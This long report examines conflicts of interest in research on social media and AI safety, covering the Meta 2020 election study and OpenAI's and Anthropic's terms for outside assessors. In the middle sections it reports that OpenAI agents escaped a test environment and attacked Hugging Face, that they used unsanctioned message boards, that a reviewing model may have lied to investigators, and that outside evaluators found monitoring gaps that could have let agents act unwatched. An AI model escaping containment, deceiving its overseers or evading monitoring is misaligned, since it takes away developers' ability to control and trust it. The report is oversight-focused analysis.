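Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate the size of the problem. From 3 November 2020, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. The original paper had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had lowered the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22%, roughly half of what the paper reported. This estimate is rough because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently and the drop began nearly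 six weeks into the experiment. A surge of election rumours could also have hidden part of the changes' effect. Even without the emergency changes, the algorithm would probably still have shown people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed.

The paper's authors stood by their work and said they had always warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested, according to Jackson (2024) in *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures*. Their paper did acknowledge that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat about other algorithms is fair, but it would not lead a reader to suspect that the algorithm being studied had changed halfway through the study. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reported that the editors of *Science* published an editorial to give the caveat more prominence.

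The critique casts less doubt on the finding about polarisation. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the changes might also have affected other results, if those depend on how much misinformation people see, but they did not measure this.

Nobody outside Meta can settle this, because the full list of changes is not public. Jackson helped write a leaked congressional memo that describes 12 of the 63 changes. One demoted posts containing certain keywords about voter fraud, and Facebook withdrew it on 30 November. The drop that Bagchi and colleagues found lasted until March 2021, so this measure alone cannot explain it.

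The academics had registered their analyses in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to its feed. A company that knows it is being studied could improve its product while the study runs. Bagchi and colleagues raise this possibility without accusing Meta of it. The false claims of fraud also gave Meta a good enough reason to change the feed.

Researchers have since found ways to run such experiments without a platform's help. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, from the New York University centre that Tucker co-directs, describes a study by Piccardi and colleagues, who reranked posts expressing hostility towards political opponents and found that this changed how people felt about the other side. Meta had not let the 2020 team try new designs of that kind. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) reports that another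 group studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's involvement and found that the platform's algorithm moved users' political opinions to the right. The researchers suspected that an algorithm has lasting effects on users, so that switching it off later changes little. Both studies differed from the Meta experiment in platform and design, so they don't refute it, but they make it harder to generalise Meta's result to all social media.

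### How many papers have undisclosed ties

The 2020 team was open about working with Meta. Many other researchers have been less open about their ties, according to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026). This preprint is by the four researchers who wrote about industrial selection.

The researchers searched OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly work, for articles on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They then used overlaps between the articles' reference lists to identify the core of the field, 295 articles by 1,210 authors. Using OpenAlex and the companies' award announcements, they looked for authors who had received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked there, or written papers with the companies' staff. They checked every funding and employment tie by hand. A tie counted only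 if it fell within the journal's disclosure period, which ranges from three years at *Nature* to five at *Science*.

By this measure, 49% of the articles had at least one author with a tie, but only 20% disclosed one anywhere in the text. The remaining 29% are the "nearly one-third" in the headline of UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Only 21% of the authors had a tie, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support.

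Company ties were also common among editors and reviewers. About a third of the articles with an academic editor had one with a recent company tie, and none of the published articles mentioned the tie. Of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named, 30% had ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the articles had a company tie among their authors, editors or reviewers, assuming that anonymous reviewers had ties at a similar rate and that each article had two reviewers.

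That last figure is the least certain, because reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who do not. The 49% also depends on a broad definition of a tie, which includes writing a single paper with a Microsoft employee, even if the author's next article is about Facebook. Joint work was the most common tie. The unpaid academics in the 2020 election study would also count as having a tie. That seems reasonable given what Wagner saw, but a joint paper is a much weaker tie than a salary.

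However, the search missed many ties. When the team checked editors' CVs, it found that public records had shown company funding in only 14% of the years in which the editors received it. Shareholdings, consulting and unrestricted gifts mostly leave no public record. The true proportion of articles with ties could therefore be well above 49%.

The preprint cannot show that the ties changed anyone's work. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie, but companies may seek out researchers who are already prominent, or company data may help researchers become prominent. Articles with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and rare in research on how the platforms work. Companies may have steered researchers towards studying users' behaviour, or supported people who already studied it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether researchers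 with ties reached conclusions more favourable to the companies, so social media research still has no equivalent of the Cochrane comparison of drug trials.

They disclosed their own ties in some detail, including Microsoft's funding and computing credits for a centre that two of them belong to. They withheld their data to avoid identifying individual researchers, so outsiders cannot check whether they classified a particular author correctly.

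### Joint papers on AI safety

An AI company could offer a university lab every protection used in the 2020 project and still control much of what the lab can find out. For example, academics and company staff might study whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to distressed users. The academics take no money, register their analysis and have the final say over the paper. But the company holds the conversations and uses its own software to identify distressed users. If it adds a filter halfway through the study, the academics may attribute the resulting improvement to the model and never learn that the filter existed.

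To rule this out, the academics would need a dated record of every change to the model, its instructions and its filters during the study. They would also need a description of all the relevant data the company holds, because the 2020 team could not press for data it did not know about. The company could provide both without handing over private conversations. It might still refuse an experiment, but if the academics could publish a list of refused requests, readers would at least know which questions the paper had left out.

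AI researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying models they can download and run on their own computers, where no company can change the model during an experiment. But they still need a company's permission to study its unreleased models or how millions of people use its chatbot.

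## OpenAI's outside assessors in 2026

AI developers show METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all outside academia, things that few professors ever see, such as unreleased models, training records and internal safety tests. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from all four work inside the company. At least two of them, METR and Transluce, refuse payment for such work, as did the academics who studied Facebook with Meta. The assessors still need OpenAI's permission to start work or to return.

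METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies what AI models can do and whether people could lose control of them. It began inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent around the end of 2023, according to METR's list of announcements. Christiano is now a member of OpenAI's SSC and has an old tie to one of the company's assessors.

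### Six days on site

After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate what the agents had done and why. Two were from METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of their work in unusual detail.

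The outside assessors took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse the records, which they valued at roughly $400,000 over six days. This was not much of a gift, since they used it to read OpenAI's own data. But help in kind can bias a study even if the researchers have no wish to please anyone, and here it affected the evidence. The three assessors had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied on Sol, which was one of the two models whose agents had joined the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

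On 29 July OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models had taken part, how they had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide what they did. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed publicly the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, and the answer was largely yes, because an estimated 30–40% of the test's targets had no permitted solution. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in asking it, since the answer could shift some of the blame to the test. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

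METR had also said that the access needed for a thorough investigation includes running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The three investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

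OpenAI at first allowed two days and then invited the investigators back twice. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196, including some of the same ones, using a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators could then check that they had the great majority of the relevant activity. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI deserves credit for this access, but it could have stopped after two days, and the public would have received a much poorer report.

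OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report before publication. Wijk and colleagues stated at the top that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One passage they marked concerned how the internal model was trained and used. This statement helps readers see roughly where the gaps are, but it does not cover less direct influence. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. These changes may have improved the report, but readers cannot compare the versions.

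The terms of a second exercise that summer were more restrictive. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public summary was broad, and OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it, which METR and Redwood could not then disclose independently. Both expected more openness in future evaluations.

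### Altman's pledge and the three dismissals

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside assessors more access, and promised them "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang, the three safety researchers who then appealed to the SSC. At least two of them say the company objected to their contacts with such assessors.

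Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him orally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not explain what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He thinks OpenAI actually dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

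Mikita Balesni was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher, warned that anyone at OpenAI who worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

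OpenAI denies all of this. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders said an internal investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter discussed, and that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. They also agreed with the letter that it should remain possible to monitor models, and said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed the statement in full.

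The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have been doing his job when he talked to METR and still have told METR something that OpenAI's rules forbade. Whether he did depends on what he said, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The company has a good reason to keep employment matters private, but its silence means that the remaining staff cannot tell what they could be fired for saying to an assessor. They will probably say less than the rules allow, whichever side is right about the dismissals.

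Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. In November, OpenAI announced METR as one of four assessors, but with a narrower task than METR had proposed.

### The agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced the agreements the same week California sued it over losing control of AI agents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 such incidents. The lawsuit cannot have prompted the agreements, because OpenAI was already finalising them in October. OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls.

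In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of what OpenAI and Apollo published about the terms. The comparison draws on those passages, Transluce's announcement and press reports. Dashes mark unconfirmed terms.

| | Transluce | Apollo Research | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Six weeks from early December | Four months | – | – |
| Access | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected safety tests, transcripts and safety documents | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
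| Payment | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | – | None, under METR's general policy | – |
| Who approves staff | OpenAI | – | – | – |
| Contact with employees | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others | – | – |
| Redactions | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | – | – |
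| What may be published | Results on released models only | Two reports; information from employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | – | Findings as the work progresses |

The American magazine Mother Jones reported that OpenAI approves the individual members of the research teams in many cases, so Transluce is probably not the only assessor whose team members OpenAI approves.

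#### Transluce

After a model's main training, OpenAI tests it for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine those tests. Outsiders otherwise have to take OpenAI's word that the tests would catch a dangerous model.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment and that OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. OpenAI can screen these people for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Screening for conflicts makes sense, because an assessor with shares in a rival developer should not read OpenAI's secrets, but it also lets OpenAI decide which interests disqualify its assessors.

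Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to grant requests, though it can still refuse them. The academics in the Meta study had no such public record of refusals. Transluce will also document its working conditions under AEF-1, a published standard for outside evaluators.

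Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The publication ban is the more serious restriction. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release, so if Transluce found a model like that to be deceptive, it could not tell the public. Transluce's terms are stricter on this point than those of the summer investigation, which allowed Wijk and colleagues to describe that model's behaviour at length in August.

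The SSC receives the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the SSC, or raise concerns with the SSC directly. This gives the committee, which has depended heavily on OpenAI for information, at least one outside source. But the arrangement protects the public only if the committee acts on what it reads, because readers of the published version will not know what the unredacted report contains about internal models.

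#### Apollo Research

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not provoke such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Stating the claims in advance prevents anyone from quietly replacing a failed claim with an easier one. But all four claims are about models, and none covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

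Apollo's most useful right is to describe the limits on its own work. If an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this on her word alone. It can look for independent proof, such as a gap in the logs, or ask OpenAI to confirm it in a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo can do the same when redactions remove the evidence for a conclusion. Readers would then learn which conclusions Apollo could not fully support because of OpenAI's decisions.

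They would not learn about the monitor, so they could not tell a trivial omission from an alarming one. The procedure could also expose the engineer, because when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm what she said, OpenAI may be able to guess who said it. An employee whom OpenAI has not approved is even more exposed, because Apollo has to involve the company before the two can discuss anything of substance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's answer that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Few people are likely to volunteer bad news through such a process so soon after the dismissals.

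#### METR

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the agreed access. OpenAI has agreed only provisionally to a second, broader METR assessment of its monitoring.

In October, METR proposed a broad survey of how a developer's agents might misbehave, and wrote that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR had proposed. A single training run is still worth examining, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May. But OpenAI chose the run, and METR's result will apply only to that run.

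### Goodfire

Goodfire's task is different enough that "assessor" may be the wrong word. It specialises in interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model that produce its behaviour. It will use its own software to watch OpenAI's training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help to correct it. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

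That work may do more for safety than a critical report would, for example if Goodfire finds out why a model deceives its users and OpenAI fixes the problem. But a firm that helps to build a model is badly placed to judge it, because it would be judging its own work. Goodfire also has commercial reasons to want the project to go well. It is venture-funded, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion when it raised $150 million, according to Latent Space, a podcast on AI engineering. A success at OpenAI would also help it attract other developers as customers.

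Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, about four times its valuation, and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's founders care about staying independent, or at least expect to do better alone, but it does not rule out a later sale. An assessor that OpenAI might one day buy has a stronger reason to please it than any fee could provide. OpenAI could remove much of this problem by describing Goodfire as a supplier.

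### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The critics are right about the wording of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself said that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. Slack access matters because an assessor who wanted to know why OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June, before the Hugging Face attack, would look at their messages before looking at the model.

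Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had the final say on much of what the assessors would investigate and gave each assessor different terms. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, although its main points rest on the published terms. According to Mowshowitz, the three dismissed researchers saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and said the conditions would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted. Balesni recalled that in his last week he watched outside assessors bargain with the company over small improvements in access. He said nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why the assessors had to negotiate for access that Altman had already promised.

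OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with assessors, said the assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. CNA noted that developers worry evaluators could carry proprietary information to competitors, and METR regularly works for both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR also reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

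Those worries justify screening, locked-down devices and some redactions. It is harder to see why OpenAI should also approve each employee an assessor may speak to, when the assessor has already passed its screening and works under its confidentiality rules. Nathan Calvin of Encode took a middle view, calling the projects reasonable collaborations and a good thing if they lead to broader ones. Transluce and Apollo can both explain how restrictions affected their conclusions, an important improvement in the terms since the summer, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions from their monitoring test.

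None of the four had published an assessment under the new agreements by late November, which is unsurprising so soon after they signed. OpenAI has announced a likely follow-up with Transluce in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. It would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model, which is closer to examining the company's conduct. OpenAI has not announced a date for employee-like access.

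### What Anthropic has done

Altman promised to match a pledge made by Anthropic. As of late November, there appears to be no public record that the embedded evaluators Anthropic promised have started work. However, Anthropic had already allowed METR to conduct a long study of the company, and METR published the results on 5 November.

For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied and interviewed the company's staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gave the estimate's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also compared Anthropic's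 public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

Anthropic removed so much from the study that METR said some of the findings most important to its view of the risk were missing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, did not dispute this. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a statement published by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic removed the material because it was commercially sensitive and because it could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a fairly good safety argument. But both reasons apply to the same passages, so readers cannot tell how much Anthropic would have removed if it had no competitors.

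Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. An estimate that AI is doubling the pace of its research might alarm regulators but could easily please investors, so letting METR publish the estimate is only modest evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. The finding about its risk report is better evidence, because no company wants to hear that it told the public too little. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy.

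McCandlish said the study began well before the September pledge and is separate from it, so Anthropic should not yet get credit for keeping that pledge, even though METR may have seen more of Anthropic's internal data than of OpenAI's.

### The need to be invited back

METR can afford to refuse the companies' money because it is funded by donations, and it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's *Featured Research* confirms that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use. But METR still depends on the companies for access to unreleased models. For the period between October 2025 and November 2026, its list of announcements shows seven tests or reviews of Anthropic's models and systems and three of OpenAI's, not counting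 the Hugging Face report. Nearly all this work needed the company's cooperation.

Access is therefore a secondary interest, just as a fee is. An assessor drafting a harsh paragraph knows the company will decide whether she sees the next model. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that METR's and Redwood's access to future incidents depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill, and that no other industry would call such a report independent. The commenter also thought the investigators had done a great job under the terms they were given.

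METR has published weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and accused Anthropic of understating a risk, and both companies have continued to work with it. This suggests that the need for access has not silenced METR. However, the public can't see which questions an assessor dropped during negotiations because she thought the company would refuse, and Balesni's account suggests that such negotiations take considerable effort. A company can also tolerate moderate criticism if a report makes its safety work look more credible overall.

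A financial auditor's client also pays the fee and may replace the auditor the next year, but a listed company generally has to have one. OpenAI can have fewer assessors, or none. It can also choose among several and expand the projects that suit it best. Industrial selection, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues described among individual scientists, could work on whole organisations in this way. For example, if OpenAI extended its work with Goodfire in 2027 and let its work with METR lapse, it would change what outsiders study without influencing any finding.

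Transluce faces this problem most immediately. Its six-week pilot should end in January, and the larger assessment it hopes for is due soon afterwards, on terms that it and OpenAI have not finalised. Transluce may well be writing about OpenAI's tests while negotiating for better access to them. OpenAI could easily remove most of this pressure by signing the agreement for the larger assessment before it reads the pilot report.

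## Disclosure and recusal rules for AI safety research

A professor who studies AI safety may have to follow separate conflict-of-interest rules from the conference that publishes her paper, the journal that asks her for a review, her university, and any testing organisation she works with. Nearly all of these rules rely on disclosure, and only a few require her to give anything up.

### Conferences, journals and the economists' rule

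Since 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has required authors to disclose who funded their work and any related financial interests. The disclosure goes in the acknowledgements, which authors leave out of the version sent to reviewers to stay anonymous. The people who decide whether to accept a paper therefore don't see this information, although readers of the published version do.

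NeurIPS and ICML, another leading conference, also ask reviewers to list their recent employers, co-authors and supervisors, and try to avoid sending them papers from anyone on the list. This catches a reviewer who worked at OpenAI last year, but can easily miss one whose lab runs its experiments on credits from OpenAI.

Few researchers would want to give up anonymous review, because it protects unknown authors from reviewers who favour famous names. A conference could keep authors anonymous but tell reviewers when one has a financial tie to the maker of a product the paper tests, without naming the company. Reviewers would sometimes guess the company, but knowing that an author works for a company as large as Google does little to identify them.

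*Nature* and *Science* ask authors to disclose financial and non-financial interests, and expect reviewers to tell the editor about their own. If a contract forbids authors to reveal an interest, *Nature* lets them state that a confidentiality agreement prevents them from disclosing it. Some of OpenAI's outside testers might need to make that statement, because their agreement makes its own terms confidential. Readers would then know that an interest exists but couldn't judge how large it is.

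Economists have a more demanding rule, which they adopted after a scandal. In 2006 Frederic Mishkin of Columbia University co-wrote a reassuring report on Iceland's financial system, two years before the country's banks collapsed. Iceland's chamber of commerce had paid him $124,000, and the 2010 documentary *Inside Job* made the fee notorious. Around the same time Gerald Epstein and Jessica Carrick-Hagenbarth found that prominent financial economists seldom mentioned their ties to financial firms when they wrote about reforming finance. Nearly 300 economists then asked the American Economic Association, which publishes several of the field's leading journals, for a code of ethics. In January 2012 the association announced that its authors must disclose:

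- every interested party that has given them at least $10,000 in total over the past three years, counting grants, fees and help in kind such as access to data
- paid or unpaid posts as an officer or director of any organisation with a stake in the subject
- the same interests of close relatives and partners
- whether anybody else had the right to review the paper before it circulated.

An interested party can have an ideological or political stake as well as a financial one. If a confidentiality agreement covers the support, authors must say so and disclose as much as the agreement permits. The association also urges economists to follow the rule in newspaper articles and testimony to legislators.

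This rule would suit AI safety research better than the conferences' own rules. It covers in-kind help, which is how AI companies support many of the labs that study them. It also covers unpaid posts, so even an adviser paid $1 a year would have to list the company. Papers would have to disclose a company's right to review drafts. In fairness to the companies, the rule would also cover grants from foundations that exist to reduce the dangers of AI.

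Some AI researchers already disclose more than they have to. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, a paper about how models rate gambles and stock trades, has an author who works in internal audit at NatWest, a British bank. According to a note on the first page, NatWest had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. The paper's reporting checklist also includes questions about free model access and relatives, which makes it closer to the economists' rule than to the NeurIPS one.

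### RAND's list of who would profit

Most disclosures name a company and leave readers to work out why it matters. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) explains why the companies it names matter. The paper, written under the RAND Corporation's conflict-of-interest policy, ranks the most useful things that governments and companies could do to protect AI systems. Three of its twelve authors work for Irregular, which tests and audits models for frontier developers and governments, and two of those three co-founded it and own shares. A fourth, Everett Smith, contributed while at RAND and is now a co-founder of Watertight AI, a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents.

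The disclosure statement lists the recommendations that would help each company. If governments and developers adopted detailed specifications for attacking models to find weaknesses, or protocols for auditing AI companies, that could "expand the market for services that Irregular provides". Rules on what AI agents may do and on managing the risks they create could do the same for Watertight AI. Five of the paper's ten highest-ranked priorities match a recommendation that the statement links to one of the two companies.

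More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society did the ranking, not the authors, and many people with no commercial interest also think that AI companies need audits. However, the statement also discloses that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop that produced the rankings. That disclosure is probably the most useful sentence in the statement, because a sponsor can influence an answer through the wording of the question.

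The statement's list leaves out the interest of another author's employer, Palo Alto Networks, although the paper gives her affiliation. Palo Alto Networks is a large cybersecurity company that would presumably also sell more if the world took AI security more seriously. It has less at stake in one paper than a start-up does, but a large drug company also has less at stake in one trial than a small one does.

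RAND also had outside reviewers check the paper. They had no financial interest in any organisation that the recommendations could affect, and they read the disclosure statement first. RAND asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. These questions are much better than the usual request for comments because reviewers then know where to look. RAND did not publish the answers with the statement, so readers don't know what the reviewers found.

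### How disclosure affects advisers and listeners

Gekker and colleagues justify showing the statement to reviewers by citing research that knowing about a conflict "sharpens their scrutiny", but the experimental evidence on disclosure is less encouraging.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known experiment in 2005 as *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students guessed how much money was in a jar of coins and earned more the closer they came. They saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but each got a suggestion from an adviser who had studied it up close. Some advisers earned more when the student's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Only half of the students whose advisers earned more from high guesses learned how their adviser was paid.

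Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average, and the students they advised guessed about $14.20. When advisers had a hidden conflict, the average suggestion was about $20.20 and the average guess about $16.80. When the conflict was disclosed, these rose to about $24.20 and $18.10. Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6.10, compared with $3.40 for those who didn't. But this extra $2.70 was less than the $4 that advisers added after disclosure, so the students' guesses were higher than without disclosure, which left them worse off and the advisers better off.

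Cain and his co-authors offered two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser may exaggerate because she expects listeners to discount what she says, and she may feel freer to exaggerate once she has warned them. Listeners find it hard to ignore a number after they have heard it, even if they know that the adviser wanted them to guess high.

Advisers in the experiment were paid to make students overestimate the value of a jar of coins. They met their listeners once and had no professional standards to follow, whereas scientists have reputations to lose. Later experiments changed some of these conditions and had less discouraging results. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, having to disclose it led many of them to avoid it. Similarly, some doctors in Massachusetts seem to have stopped taking drug companies' money once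 the payments became public. Disclosure may do more good by discouraging ties than by informing people. Sah has also found that disclosure can make advice less biased when it reminds advisers of a professional duty to put the client first.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the people who hear it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that people trusted an adviser less after she disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow her advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when somebody else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A reader alone with a paper feels little of this pressure, but it may be strong for a student whose supervisor discloses a tie to a start-up, or for a committee member whose colleague declares an interest and then argues her case.

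The closest test of RAND's approach was a randomised trial that Leslie John, Loewenstein and two colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2019. A medical journal sent 1,480 manuscripts to reviewers and showed some reviewers the authors' disclosures. Those who saw the disclosures rated the papers no lower, even when the authors had conflicts. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that disclosures sharpen reviewers' scrutiny, at least when nobody tells reviewers how to use them. RAND's two questions might provide that guidance, but the trial did not test anything like them.

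Readers can also discount company-funded research too much. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in funding source and rigor. The doctors were less willing to believe trials with company funding, and they marked down rigorous trials about as much as weak ones. An AI developer that funds an excellent study could fairly object to being treated this way. People evidently find it hard to judge how much a disclosure should lower their trust in a study, which is one reason to look for rules that don't require them to.

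### Proposals for stricter enforcement

Bak-Coleman and colleagues would start by enforcing the rules that journals already have. They found papers that acknowledged company funding but declared no competing interests. They attribute this more to the norms of the field, and to researchers seeing their own ties as irrelevant, than to concealment. They propose asking authors, reviewers and editors about conflicts several times during publication, keeping a database of conflicts that all journals share, and checking old papers for undisclosed ties.

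They would also punish omissions. An author who failed to disclose would face mandatory retraction, a reviewer would lose their place in the pool, and an editor would also face consequences. In the blog post *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and has taken no industry money accepts the case for disclosure but thinks a correction may often be enough. The philosopher also doubts that the conflicts matter much in philosophy, since most philosophers who write about AI are critical of it.

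The point about corrections is right. If an author forgot to list a small grant but her analysis is sound, retracting the paper takes away evidence that readers could have weighed with the grant added. Retraction makes sense when the hidden tie gives good reason to doubt the results. The point about philosophy is weaker, because industrial selection can promote people whose work suits companies even if the field as a whole doesn't become friendly to industry.

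A shared database would save researchers from filling in the same form repeatedly and would reveal ties they disclosed to one journal but not another. It would miss ties that researchers never disclosed unless AI companies also had to report them. The public record of payments to American doctors works because companies have to report the payments.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues doubt that disclosure rules are enough, even if enforced. They would end the exemption that sometimes lets companies publish experiments on users in journals without approval from an ethics board, which university scientists almost always need. They would also have independent boards decide which academics get sensitive data, so that a company could not choose who studies it. If a company has suppressed research, a government could make it release internal studies after a delay, or at least list the experiments it has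 run.

That last idea would give AI researchers the kind of record that exposed the missing antidepressant trials. A bare list of a company's safety tests would show how many results the company had withheld, while revealing little about how to build the model. Its proponents acknowledge that a company may run fewer tests if it has to disclose them. A law that also required certain tests would reduce that risk.

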